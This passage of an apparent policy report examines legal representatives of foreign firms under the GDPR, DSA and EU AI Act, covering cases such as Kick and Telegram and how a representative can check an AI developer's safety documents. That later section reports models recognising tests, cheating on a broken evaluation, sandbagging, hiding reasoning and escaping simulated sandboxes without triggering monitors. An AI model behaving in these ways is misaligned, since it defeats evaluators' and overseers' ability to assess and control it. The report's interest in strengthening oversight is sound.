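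Clearview is contesting a £7.5 million fine in Britain, and the case reached the Court of Appeal in October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, describes it as a test of how far UK law reaches companies abroad. Clearview argues that its technology does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business, according to Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*. The first argument concerns whether the law covers Clearview at all, and a company that the law doesn't cover has no duty to appoint a representative.

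P has more to lose by defying the EU than Clearview did, because it has European customers and would lose sales if the AI Office restricted its model. Clearview told the authorities that it had no EU customers.

DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, is a closer match for P. On 28 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked the companies behind its chatbot what personal data they collected and where they stored it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the authority ordered them to stop processing the data of people in Italy immediately, and it opened an investigation. It did not need a representative to reach the companies. An authority that already has grounds to act can do so quickly without the company's help, but it needs that help to find out what is happening inside the service and to be sure that the company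 has obeyed.

### Who reports a data breach

Personal-data breaches, such as a hacker copying customer records, are the nearest thing in the GDPR to an AI incident. Under Article 33, a controller must notify the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The notification must describe what happened, roughly how many people and records it affected, the likely consequences, and what the controller is doing about it. If the controller does not have all the details at once, it can send them in stages.

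The company has the duty to report a data breach. A representative may send the notification if its mandate provides for that, but the company remains responsible, and the representative can hardly fill in the form without the company's help. The 72-hour deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of the breach, whether or not it has told the representative.

Suppose P discovers at nine on a Monday morning that someone has copied its European users' chat logs. P has until nine on Thursday morning to notify. If P's engineers investigate until Wednesday evening and only then e-mail R, R has one night to prepare and send the notification, and could miss the deadline even with a template ready. AI incidents have their own deadlines, but a representative who learns of an incident only from the provider will face the same difficulty.

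A foreign company also has more authorities to notify. A company with its main establishment in Dublin can normally deal with one lead authority, the Irish one, over a breach that affects people across the EU. Lawyers call this the "one-stop shop". The EDPB's Guidelines 9/2022, on breach notification, state that a representative's presence in a member state does not trigger the one-stop shop, so the foreign company must notify the authority in every member state where affected people live. If P's stolen chat logs came from users in all 27 member states, R might have to help notify 27 national authorities by Thursday morning.

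This matters less for duties under the AI Act, because the AI Office supervises general-purpose models for the whole EU. But one incident can fall under both laws. If an attacker gets into P's servers and takes chat logs as well as model weights, P would have to report to the AI Office and notify data protection authorities across Europe, and R would be helping with both through one e-mail contact.

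### Korea's agents on paper

South Korea has required large foreign companies to appoint domestic agents for privacy since 2019. The agent handles complaints from the public, notifies people and the authorities of data leaks, and submits documents when the regulator investigates. The law goes further than the GDPR by listing leak notification among the agent's tasks. If the agent breaks the rules, the law treats the violation as the company's own, as does Korea's later AI Basic Act.

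Lawmakers and the regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, became unhappy with how companies used the system. Some companies had a Korean subsidiary but appointed a law firm or a small service company as their agent instead. Critics complained that such agents met the legal requirement without giving Korean users or officials anyone who could get a problem solved.

Korea's National Assembly amended the privacy law in 2025, with effect from 2 October. If a foreign company that must have an agent has set up or controls a company in Korea, it now has to appoint that company as its agent. It must also manage and supervise its agent. The reform makes it harder for a foreign company to have an outside firm deal with the regulator in place of its Korean business.

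Requiring a foreign company to appoint its Korean subsidiary as its agent should make the agent more responsive, because a subsidiary has colleagues at headquarters and a Korean business that a dispute with the regulator could damage. But the subsidiary's staff may not know what happened in a data leak. The company's duty to supervise its agent could do more to address this if the regulator interprets it as a duty to keep the agent informed. A foreign company with no Korean subsidiary can still appoint a law firm.

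A law firm may still be useful as a representative. DeepSeek appointed one as its Korean agent on 10 February 2025, less than two weeks after the Italian order. Within days, DeepSeek acknowledged to the commission that it had partly neglected Korean privacy law, and on 15 February it suspended new downloads of its app in the country. The agent gave the commission someone to talk to, but DeepSeek itself had to decide to cooperate and suspend the downloads. It is hard to say how much the agent contributed, since a company that has decided to cooperate will probably appoint an agent anyway.

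### How much this record can tell us about R

The published cases are a skewed sample, because representatives who promptly forward a letter and return a good answer rarely make the news, unlike a company that ignores €100 million in fines. There seems to be no public survey of how many foreign companies appoint GDPR representatives, or of how often authorities contact these representatives and get what they asked for. Such a survey would be difficult because companies don't have to tell any authority whom they have appointed, so someone would have to read thousands of privacy notices.

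Still, some companies do respond to pressure to appoint a representative. According to WSGR Data Advisor, the Dutch authority took similar action against WhatsApp in 2014, under the law before the GDPR. Before the fine became final, WhatsApp set up an establishment in Ireland, which gave Europe's authorities much more than a representative would have. Locatefamily.com, by contrast, would not even disclose its location. The requirement seems to work best on companies that want to stay in the market, as P probably does.

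The evidence on contact is moderately encouraging, since a law firm can serve as a point of contact if its client wants to be reached. There is much less evidence on whether a representative can know enough to vouch for what the company says. The GDPR requires the representative to keep a record, but the company is responsible for its accuracy. Nobody in these cases asked a representative to confirm that the company's account of itself was true, which a frontier AI developer's representative must do.

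None of the representatives or agents in these cases had the authority to change what the company did. LexisNexis argued in court that only World Compliance could provide the remedies Rondón wanted. Making representatives liable would not have given them that authority, though it might have led them to charge more, demand indemnities or turn away the riskiest clients, who are the ones a regulator most needs to reach. Liability could still be useful for the representative's own duties, because a firm that can be fined for not having the record has a good reason to insist on getting it.

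## How representatives have worked under the Digital Services Act

The DSA regulates online intermediaries such as social networks, marketplaces and web hosts, and has applied in full since 17 February 2024. It gives legal representatives a stronger position than the GDPR does, at least on paper. Two platforms based outside the EU show how this has worked in practice. The streaming site Kick went without a representative for a year and a half, while the messaging app Telegram appointed a service company in Brussels.

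### What Article 13 requires

Under Article 13, a provider that offers services in the EU without an establishment there must designate a legal representative in one of the member states where it offers them. BIPT, the Belgian telecoms regulator, publishes a form for this.

The provider must also give its representative "necessary powers and sufficient resources" to cooperate with authorities efficiently and on time, and to comply with their decisions. The GDPR has no such rule. The AI Act similarly requires the provider to "enable" its representative to perform its tasks, but this requirement is vaguer and doesn't mention complying with decisions.

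Article 13 of the DSA allows authorities to hold the representative liable for breaches of the DSA, alongside the provider. In *Rondon*, the High Court found that the GDPR has no article creating such liability. Article 13 doesn't specify when an authority should pursue the representative, and making a service company liable for a platform's moderation doesn't give it the ability to moderate the platform.

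The provider must publish the representative's name and contact details and send them to the Digital Services Coordinator in the representative's country. The Coordinator is the national authority that supervises online services under the DSA.

Pecoraro (2025) explains in *The Jean Pormanove Streamer Affair, A Dark French Affair* that the member state where a foreign provider's representative is based has the main responsibility for supervising the provider. If the provider has appointed nobody, every member state may act. The Commission takes the lead on platforms designated as very large, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A smaller foreign platform therefore chooses its regulator by deciding where to appoint its representative.

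### Kick, by date

Kick is based in Australia. Its leading French channel drew about 15,000 viewers an evening and showed two men suffering violence and humiliation while the audience paid to keep watching. The men were Raphaël Graven, known as Jean Pormanove, and a vulnerable man under guardianship. Where no other source is named, the dates come from Pecoraro.

- In early December 2024 Kick banned the channel over Nazi salutes and the slapping of a disabled person. The channel was back on 10 December. Five days later the news site Mediapart exposed the abuse, and a prosecutor then opened a preliminary investigation.
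- In January 2025 the Bundesnetzagentur, the German coordinator, formally asked Kick to appoint a representative in the EU.
- On 18 August Graven died on air, during a broadcast of around 300 hours, according to Blocman (2026), in *Death of live streamer on kick.com*.
- On 20 August Arcom, the French coordinator, announced that Kick had a representative in Malta.
- On 22 August Malta's coordinator, the Malta Communications Authority (2025), issued a statement about Kick. The Malta Communications Authority had received no notification of a representative, although Kick had updated its website that day to name one in Malta.
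- On 29 August Kick sent the notification, naming Dr Ryan Barwari. The Malta Communications Authority's *Statement by the MCA* (2025) dates its power to supervise Kick from that day. Kick gives his address as Contact Advisory Services Ltd, a company in Birkirkara.
- On 19 December, as Blocman reports, a Paris court refused to block Kick in France but ordered it to keep Graven's channel offline there.

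### What a representative could have changed

If Kick had appointed a representative in January, the French authorities would have had an EU address to write to. After Graven's death, Kick claimed that it had never received a request from the authorities to close the channel. A dated letter to a representative would have settled whether that was true.

A representative might also have prevented a mistake on 22 August, when Kick unblocked the dead man's channel. According to Arcom, Kick said it did this because officials wanted to examine the videos and there was no other way to let them. Pecoraro points out that Kick could have sent the files directly or made them visible only to the authorities. A competent lawyer in Malta could have resolved this by phone, without access to Kick's systems.

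Only Kick's moderators could have stopped the abuse. The Paris court found that Kick had known of problematic content on the channel since at least December 2024, and the ban that month shows that it could take the channel down. The last broadcast ran in public for more than twelve days. A representative who saw it on the first evening could only have alerted the moderators, who could watch the same stream and end it.

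Until Kick appointed a representative, the coordinators of all the member states had the power to investigate it, fine it or go to a judge. The appointment gave Malta the main responsibility, so Arcom had less authority over Kick afterwards than before. Yet Pecoraro's chronology lists only one step by a coordinator before Graven's death, the German request. A working paper from the University of Birmingham, *Humiliation, Abuse, and Death Live on Air* (2025), blames the platform, the media regulator, the judicial and police authorities and political leaders. That seems fair, and Kick had no representative during those months who could share the blame.

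In the regulators' defence, enforcement against a company with no office in the EU is hard, as the unpaid Clearview fines showed. The courts may also refuse the strongest measures. The French government asked for a six-month block on all of Kick, but the Paris court found this disproportionate because unlawful content made up "far less than 1%" of what the French-language platform carried. Besides the order on the channel, the court ordered Kick to remove copies of the violent scenes as soon as it became aware of them. Kick would have to pay €10,000 for each breach of either order, for up to a year.

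The defendant was Kick Streaming Pty Ltd, the Australian company. The French state did not need to sue Barwari, and nothing suggests he could have carried out the order himself.

Little is publicly known about what Malta has done with its new responsibility. The Malta Communications Authority's *Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026) records one notification of a representative during the year, which must be Kick's, but it lists no investigation or penalty and doesn't name Kick. At the end of 2025 the authority's register held 25 online platforms, of which 23 were small or micro businesses and none were large. Pecoraro raises the problem of forum shopping, where a company picks the regulator it expects to suit it best, but there is no evidence that Kick chose Malta for that reason. Private talks may have achieved something. Any lack of visible enforcement after August 2025 would be the regulator's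 failing, and nothing public suggests that Barwari lost a letter or left one unanswered.

### Telegram's representative in Brussels

Telegram has its headquarters in Dubai and its operating company in the British Virgin Islands. In May 2024 it confirmed that it had set up a representative in Brussels, as Brussels Signal's *Telegram confirms efforts to comply with EU censorship rules* (2024) reported. The representative is a company called European Digital Services Representative (EDSR).

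Belgium therefore supervises Telegram, as *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission* (Virkkunen, 2025) confirms. This depends on EDSR's address and on Telegram having too few users for the Commission to take over. Telegram publishes the user figure itself, and EDSR can pass it on to an authority but would need Telegram's own data to check it. In April 2026, more than 80 NGOs and experts concerned about large networks sharing sexual material without consent asked the Commission to investigate Telegram and designate it under the DSA, according to *Telegram should face EU probe over facilitating abuse networks, NGOs say* (MLex, 2026).

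Telegram's *User guidance for the EU Digital Services Act* states that authorities that want to contact Telegram "can obtain the necessary contact details" from EDSR, in English or French. On this description, EDSR mainly tells officials whom to write to. The guidance does not mention any power to answer for Telegram or to remove a channel.

Article 13 requires a representative with the powers and resources to comply with decisions, and supplying contact details falls well short of that. EDSR's mandate may give it more powers than Telegram's website shows. Telegram could argue that contacting its own staff directly is quicker than going through a Brussels office, which is surely right when a removal is urgent, but its representative must still have those powers and resources. BIPT, Belgium's coordinator, does not report having ruled on whether this arrangement satisfies Article 13.

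BIPT has nevertheless got Telegram to remove content. The regulator's *Rapport annuel d’activités relatif à l’application du règlement (UE) 2022/2065* (2025), published under its French initials, IBPT, describes a complaint from the Netherlands about lists on a public channel that gave female students' personal details and rated their sexual performance. The complainants had asked unsuccessfully for the lists to be removed. The Dutch coordinator passed the complaint to BIPT, which contacted Telegram several times, and Telegram removed the lists.

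In the same year, Estonia ordered Telegram to act against Russian channels that were under EU sanctions. Telegram did not reply at first, but it deleted the channels after BIPT contacted it. BIPT also reminded Telegram of its duties. BIPT did not formally become coordinator until January 2025 and opened no formal investigation in 2024, so it obtained both removals by asking for them.

It is hard to tell what EDSR contributed. IBPT writes that it contacted "the platform" but does not say whether the messages went through EDSR. Estonia's order may have gone unanswered because EDSR failed to forward it, Telegram ignored it, or it went to the wrong address.

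BIPT's *Annual Activity Report on the application of the Digital Services Act* for 2025 covers the three complaints that BIPT handled itself that year, all about Telegram. Two alleged that Telegram had no working way to report illegal content, and one of those complainants had also struggled to contact the company. The third concerned Telegram's duties to explain its moderation decisions and deal with appeals, and BIPT was still analysing it at the end of the year. BIPT asked Telegram for information on all three but does not report how quickly or fully Telegram answered.

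Other countries' coordinators also sent BIPT eight orders, four to remove content and four to provide information. All eight concerned one provider with a representative in Belgium. BIPT does not name the provider, but it is most likely Telegram. In some cases the provider had already acted, and in three cases BIPT sent it further questions. The total number of requests is probably higher, since BIPT believes that courts and police send far more requests directly to Telegram.

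The volume is much larger under a separate EU law on terrorist content, for which Telegram also has a representative in Brussels. Kroet (2025), in *Belgian watchdog checking Telegram for EU anti-terror compliance*, reported that BIPT learned of 454 cross-border orders in 2024. BIPT's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives 212 for 2025. All of these orders concerned Telegram.

The terrorist-content law normally gives a platform one hour to remove material covered by an order. A representative that forwards orders would have to reach Telegram's moderators within minutes, including at night and at weekends. BIPT does not publish how many orders Telegram carried out on time. It was still assessing Telegram's compliance in 2025 and can impose a penalty of up to 4% of global turnover.

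EDSR's own letters would be better evidence of how it works. In April 2024, Fanta, a journalist at Follow the Money, asked the Commission for all its exchanges with EDSR since January 2023 (Fanta, 2024). The Commission replied after extending its deadline, but there seems to be no public account of what EDSR told officials or how long it took to answer them.

### The coordinators' figures

Coordinators must publish annual reports, and those from Belgium, Malta and Germany give some idea of how much enforcement there is. The German figures come from the Bundesnetzagentur's *Activity report 2025* (2026).

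| 2025 | Belgium | Germany | Malta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints under the DSA | 65 | 2,033 | 13 |
| Complaints forwarded to other coordinators | 62 | 255 | 9 |
| Matters taken up with providers | 3 complaints, 3 orders | 26 new procedures | none listed |
| Fines on providers | none listed | none | none listed |
| Notifications of a representative | not given | not given | 1 |

Only Malta counts its notifications, and none of the three gives a figure for proceedings or penalties over a missing representative. The Bundesnetzagentur's account of the infringements it pursued doesn't mention Kick. The only visible outcome of its January request is that Kick appointed a representative seven months later, after a death had made the matter urgent. Coordinators know that some providers lack representatives, because BIPT lists the problem among the topics one of their joint working groups discussed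 in 2025.

Enforcement can have an effect without fines. By the end of 2025, the Bundesnetzagentur had opened 30 procedures, on all subjects, and closed ten of them because the providers promptly fixed the problem. The other 20 were still open. Staffing may explain some of the slowness. The draft of Germany's DSA implementing law estimated a need for about 70 specialist posts, but at the end of 2025 the coordinator had 34, of which it had filled 30.

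Telegram's handling of reports is harder to excuse. People who reported content in 2024 could not get a proper answer, and in 2025 there were complaints that the reporting mechanism did not work at all. Under Article 13, BIPT could ask Telegram what powers and resources its representative, EDSR, has, and insist on more if they are too few. If EDSR had the powers but failed to act on BIPT's letters, BIPT would have a reason to hold it liable. None of the three coordinators reports any action against a representative, so it remains unclear how that liability would work in practice.

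### What an appointment settles

Appointing a representative helps by settling which country supervises a foreign platform. Without one, the platform has 27 possible supervisors, and each can leave the work to the others. Something like this seems to have happened with Kick, which got one formal request from Germany and then seven months of apparent quiet. After 29 August, Malta could no longer treat Kick as another country's responsibility, and Kick could not deny having an address in the EU.

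The students' complaint shows how this can benefit the public. They complained to the Dutch authority, which knew from EDSR's address that the case belonged in Belgium, and the Belgian regulator, BIPT, got the lists removed. EDSR didn't need to understand Telegram's moderation or have access to its systems, but the removal did depend on BIPT continuing to ask and on Telegram's moderators eventually acting.

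R provides less of this benefit under the AI Act. Because the AI Office covers the whole EU, R's location within it makes almost no difference to jurisdiction. Unlike the DSA, the AI Act also doesn't require P to notify an authority of R's appointment or publish R's name. In Kick's case, the DSA's duties let the Maltese authority find the gap by comparing Kick's website with its own records. If P claimed to have a representative but had never signed a mandate, the AI Office might not find out until it asked for a copy.

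## Checking the provider's safety documents and resigning when they fall short

Unlike LexisNexis or EDSR, R has to verify that its client's obligations "have been fulfilled", but the AI Act does not define "verify". When R opens the folder, it could be checking for any of these:

- Completeness: the documents exist and cover what the law requires.
- Consistency: the documents agree with each other and with P's public statements.
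- Truth: P's claims in the documents are correct.

R can check from its own office whether P's safety documents are complete and, to a large extent, whether they are consistent. Checking whether they are true is much harder, because most of the evidence stays inside P.

### Completeness

Annex XI of the AI Act lists what the technical documentation must contain. For any general-purpose model, this includes its intended tasks, its architecture, its training data, and the computing power and energy used to train it. For a model with systemic risk, P must also describe in detail how it evaluated the model, the results, and any adversarial testing. R can use the annex as a checklist and work through it in a day or two.

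Even this takes some judgement. Annex XI of the EU AI Act requires the information "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". Three pages on adversarial testing might be enough for one model and far too little for another, and R would have to know how dangerous P's model is to tell which applies.

If P has signed the Code of Practice, it must also give the AI Office a Model Report, normally by the day the model goes on the market. Article 54 doesn't mention this report, so R should make sure the mandate entitles it to a copy. The report contains much more evidence than Annex XI requires, and R can tick off most of the items without technical knowledge:

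- P's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold;
- the results of all relevant evaluations, and how P ran and scored them;
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- any available reports from outside evaluators, or a justification if none took part;
- a changelog, when P updates the report.

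Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) illustrates what such a check can establish. Its table of contents lists outside testing and "elicitation", the effort to draw out everything a model can do. The chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks also includes less than a page on whether the model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms. A representative could confirm that this part exists, but could not tell from so short a text whether the work behind it took three days or three months.

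### Consistency

Lawyers are good at finding contradictions between documents, and R can do this without access to the model. It can check whether the version number in the evaluation results matches the version P sells. If P advertises the model as an expert laboratory assistant but the risk assessment rates it as poor at biology, R can ask why.

R can also check dates. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code on severe risks, requires P to confirm its general plan for managing those risks at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It also requires an updated Model Report at least every six months for a provider's most capable models, with some exceptions. If R's latest copy is eight months old, R should ask whether an exception applies or P has forgotten to send the new one.

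A careful outsider can learn quite a lot from a provider's safety documents. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examined the system card (the public safety document) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. According to the card, the model's awareness of being tested scored above a set threshold in 43% of transcripts from an automated audit. cheema found the wording confusing and the results incomplete, and complained that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

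R could also compare the card with other people's tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested Mythos 5.2 before its release. The Chinese news site ifeng reported that in one of these tests the model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. This is probably compatible with Anthropic's figure of 43%, because Anthropic counted only cases in which awareness of a test shaped what the model did, while AISI counted every run in which the model considered the question. A lawyer could notice the gap and ask about it, but would find it harder to judge whether the answer was any good.

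There is also an obvious way to pass a consistency check, which is to put the same wrong figure in every document.

### Testing one claim

Suppose P writes in its Model Report that the model gives no meaningful help to an untrained person who wants to make a biological weapon. An assessor would need at least five things to verify this.

| Evidence | Why it matters | Who holds it | What R can do |
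|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | Questions that leave out the difficult steps would miss the dangerous help | P's evaluation team, or the outside firm that wrote the questions | Read P's description of it |
| Prompting effort | A model may fail at the first attempt and succeed after a week of skilled prompting | P's evaluation team | Ask how many people tried, for how long and with what tools |
| Raw transcripts | They show whether the model failed, refused or never had a fair chance | P, and outside evaluators for their own tests | Read the samples in the Model Report |
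| Model version | Further training can add abilities | P's release records | Compare version numbers and dates |
| Safeguards on or off | A filter can hide what the model knows | P's evaluation team | Ask which setting each result comes from |

The claim that a model gives "no meaningful help" might mean that the model lacks the knowledge, or that it has the knowledge but a filter blocks the answer. A determined user might get around the filter. The Code therefore requires P to give its evaluators access, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards. R would see only the filtered product through its own subscription.

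Transcripts matter because a score can be accurate but meaningless. One of AISI's own cyber evaluations had a configuration error that made it impossible to solve. Any model would fail such a test, however capable, and a reader who saw only the score would find the failure reassuring. The model AISI tested tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert.

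The five sample transcripts in the Model Report help R check P's safety tests, but so small a sample can easily miss a problem. Suppose P ran the biology test 200 times, the model gave dangerous help in ten runs, and P's automatic scoring missed all ten. The chance that five randomly chosen transcripts include none of the ten is about 77%. R would need 41 transcripts to have a 90% chance of seeing at least one, and a biologist to recognise it. The Code allows the AI Office to ask for a larger sample, but R can get one only if P agrees to provide it.

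R could not repeat the test even with full access. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, and suitable evaluators include, for example, people with a relevant PhD or three years' experience in the field. One person working for 20 eight-hour days at €300 an hour would cost €48,000, more than 23 times the annual price of Prighter's medium plan.

R's best option is to rely on somebody who has done the work. The Code normally requires independent outside evaluators to test the model as well. R can ask for their full report, check which version and safeguards they tested, and ask P's permission to confirm the main finding with them directly. This is still second-hand knowledge, but it doesn't depend entirely on P's word. (Evaluators embedded in the company could provide more of it.)

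### What more access lets an assessor find

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* argued in 2024 that an auditor who can only question a model will miss too much. Work from 2025 and 2026 gives a better idea of what more auditors can find with other kinds of access, and what they still miss.

Access to a model's internal states can reveal things that a transcript does not, and Anthropic's 43% figure came from this kind of access. According to cheema, an investigator with tools for reading those states reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings connected the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so someone with only the transcripts would undercount such cases.

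An assessor who can see only a model's actions will also miss some misbehaviour. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests in which models had to try to break out of simulated sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a model can reach. A monitor checked the models' actions but did not read their reasoning. According to ifeng, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts in the weakest sandbox succeeded without setting off an alert, compared with less than 15% for models AISI had tested earlier. The monitor still caught almost every escape that needed the most complicated actions.

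A reader also needs the details of the test to interpret these figures. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the 45% excludes the 64% of the model's runs in which it refused to try. If the model refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs there. A provider could honestly report either 45% or 16%, so R would need to know which runs P had counted.

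A legal representative can have every transcript and still miss problems in them. AISI built an automatic monitor to count how often models cheated in its evaluations, revised it several times and checked it against examples of cheating that people had found by hand. It still treats its counts as lower bounds, because the monitor may have missed some cases. A lawyer reading transcripts would probably miss more than a specialist institute does.

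### When good access does not settle the question

Assessors rely heavily on the text in which a model reasons before it answers, but that text is becoming a less complete record. According to ifeng, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing down any working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

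P's biology claim has a related problem, because a low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that it is deliberately underperforming, which researchers call "sandbagging". In December 2025, AISI published the results of an exercise that evaluated ten methods of detecting sandbagging, which suggests that researchers did not already have a reliable one.

Experts also disagree about how much a clean result proves. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on 25 interviews with people from AI companies, government, NGOs and universities, who were divided on whether "honeypots", scenarios designed to tempt a model into misbehaving, provide meaningful evidence about its behaviour in real use. In *Loss of Oversight*, the full report on those interviews, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues conclude that the conditions current oversight depends on are likely to weaken without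 intervention. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) had found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties monitors depend on were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

Testing is still worthwhile. AISI judged in May that existing techniques largely worked well for the models of the time, and it continues to consider monitoring useful. But P could test its model carefully, report the results honestly and be wrong, so it would be unreasonable to expect R to guarantee a conclusion that P's own scientists can't be sure of.

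R can reasonably expect P to disclose its doubts. The Code requires P to tell the AI Office about material changes that affect how P assesses and reduces risk, and the Code's examples include a model whose reasoning has become harder for people to read. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have acknowledged that their recent models are harder to monitor. If P's Model Report omits the subject, R has good reason to ask P about it, and can do so without access to the model.

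### Is verification only a formal check?

The provider could reply that "verify" only requires the representative to confirm that the documents exist and leave the AI Office to assess their contents.

The reply has some force. Nobody designing a rigorous inspection would assign it to a firm that the inspected company chooses and pays. Stephenson Harwood's *The Role of the Authorised Representative under the EU AI Act* (2024) also cites a recital under which representatives exist so that somebody in the EU can always give authorities the information they need about an AI system's compliance. A representative could do much of that with a well-kept folder of documents.

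The wording of Article 54 supports the opposite reading, because it requires R to check that P has fulfilled its duties, not only that P has written documents about them. The European Commission's text of Article 22 limits the equivalent check for high-risk systems to documents and a conformity procedure, so legislators knew how to require a check of paperwork alone. Such a check would also defeat the purpose of R's duty to resign, because P could breach Article 55 with a perfect set of documents, for example by describing tests it never ran, and R would have no reason to suspect it.

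Lawyers who advise on the Act mostly favour a substantive role for R. Steptoe (2024) reads Article 54 as requiring R to verify that P has complied with all its other obligations. Stephenson Harwood goes too far when it describes the representative as stepping into the provider's position "to ensure its compliance", as does a summary on the EU AI Act website that calls the representative "responsible for ensuring the AI model meets all EU regulations". R can't ensure P's compliance because it has no power over P.

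On the most workable reading, R should make reasonable enquiries. It checks the documents for completeness and consistency itself. For the important claims, it asks P for evidence, reads what outside evaluators found and follows up on discrepancies, but it does not rerun the tests. Article 55 obliges P to evaluate the model and reduce its risks, and P can do that competently and still reach a wrong answer. R therefore needs good grounds to believe that P did this work, not proof that the model is safe. A court could require more or less than this.

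### When R has reason to resign

R may have a duty to resign even if R didn't suspect a breach, because the words "has reason to consider" presumably cover facts that would have made a sensible representative suspect one.

Some cases are clearer than others:

- The folder contains no evaluation results, and P can't produce any when R asks. Annex XI requires them, so R should resign.
- P has the results but refuses to show them to R. The refusal may itself breach P's duty to enable R, which would give R reason to resign without knowing what the results contain.
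- An outside evaluator publishes a statement that P gave it an older version of the model than the one on sale. R should ask P for an explanation at once, and resign if there isn't a credible one.
- P misses the six-month deadline for updating its Model Report. The Code is voluntary, so this does not automatically breach the Act, but it weakens P's claim to be complying by following the Code.
- A biologist whom R consults thinks the test questions were too easy. On its own this is weak, since competent experts may disagree about it.

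The EU AI Act doesn't say how serious a breach must be before R has to resign. Read literally, it would oblige R to resign over a missing figure for energy use. The present tense helps a little, because R has to consider P "to be acting" contrary to its obligations, and a provider that supplies the missing figure within a week has stopped doing so. R could write a procedure into the mandate under which it sends P a written question, allows ten working days for an answer, calls a named executive, and then resigns if the breach continues. The procedure should allow R to resign without waiting when the breach is clear and the danger is serious.

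Under Article 54, R either keeps the client or reports it and resigns. The article doesn't provide for a milder step, such as confidentially warning the AI Office while staying on as representative.

### What a resignation costs and what it achieves

The representation fee may be the smallest part of what R stands to lose. A service company that charges what Prighter does would worry less about losing the fee than that other AI developers might avoid a firm known for reporting a client. A law firm may have other work for the same client at stake. If P also paid R €150,000 a year for contract advice, R would risk all of it by resigning over a biology test it didn't fully understand.

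A law firm also owes its clients confidentiality, while Article 54 obliges R to give the AI Office its reasons for resigning. These duties could conflict if R learned of the breach while advising P as its lawyer. It would be safer for P to use different firms for legal advice and representation. R would then also have less money at stake when deciding whether to resign.

Despite these drawbacks, a resignation letter that gives good reasons could be very useful to the AI Office. Officials could follow up every letter if only a few providers have systemic-risk duties. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's safety chapter assumed there would be only about 5 to 15 such providers, though they warned that the computing threshold might soon capture hundreds of models.

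Officials can act more easily on what R writes if it names the documents P failed to provide. They can do little with "We have lost confidence in P", but they know exactly which documents to demand if R writes "We asked P for its biological evaluation results on 3 September, 17 September and 1 October, and did not receive them". R can write this from its e-mail records, without access to the model.

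Outsiders cannot easily tell whether any representative has sent such a letter. Article 54 requires R to inform the AI Office but does not require anyone to publish the resignation or the reasons for it, so even P's customers might not notice that R had resigned.

P would then need a new representative, and Article 54 does not require P to tell the new representative why R left. The article also does not specify what happens to R's copy of the documentation. The AI Office should ask R for the whole file on the day the letter arrives.

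## Answering a regulator's request for information or for access to the model

While R still represents P, it will hear from the AI Office mainly through formal requests. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand information from a provider. Article 92 lets it evaluate the provider's model and demand access to do so. R may receive either demand, because its mandate allows the AI Office to write to it instead of P.

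### What a request must state and who may answer

The Commission can ask for the documentation P wrote under Articles 53 and 55, and for anything else it needs to assess P's compliance. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, a request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information wanted and the deadline. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with P before sending one.

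Outside scientists can also prompt a request. The AI Act has a Scientific Panel of up to 60 independent experts. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a third of them can ask the Commission to send a request, though the AI Office may refuse.

Under Article 91, the provider or its representative may answer the request, and a properly authorised lawyer may answer for a client. The client remains fully responsible if the answer is incomplete, incorrect or misleading. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the fines in Article 101 cover bad answers and refused access as well as breaches of the safety duties. If a provider has a turnover of €2 billion and its representative reports the wrong number of incidents because the provider's contact misread an engineer's e-mail, the provider could owe up to €60 million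 (3% of turnover) and the representative nothing.

The Act sets no standard deadline. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a period begins on the working day after the event that triggers it, and the Commission can extend it if the provider asks before it expires and gives good reasons. R can write the extension request quickly, but it needs P to supply the reasons (for example, that the engineer who ran the tests is on leave).

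Documents must reach the Commission digitally and carry a qualified electronic signature, which EU law treats as equal to a handwritten one. The Commission counts a document as received on the day it sends an acknowledgment. If a file won't open, contains a virus or has a signature that can't be verified, the Commission doesn't count it as received but must give the sender a chance to fix the problem. The regulation mainly concerns evaluations and fines, but the wording of these rules seems broad enough to cover answers under Article 91. R can be useful here without knowing anything about the model, because a Brussels law firm probably already has a qualified electronic signature, while a foreign company may never have needed one.

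The AI Office called its first letters "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company that ignores a simple request faces no fine until the Commission follows up with a binding decision, although it can be fined at once for a misleading answer. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes a similar procedure under the AI Act, in which the Commission must send a second request before it can fine a company for failing to reply. The Act itself seems stricter, because Article 101 penalises failure to comply with a request and does not exempt the first one. R should treat a "simple" request as one that P has to answer.

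### When the AI Office wants the model itself

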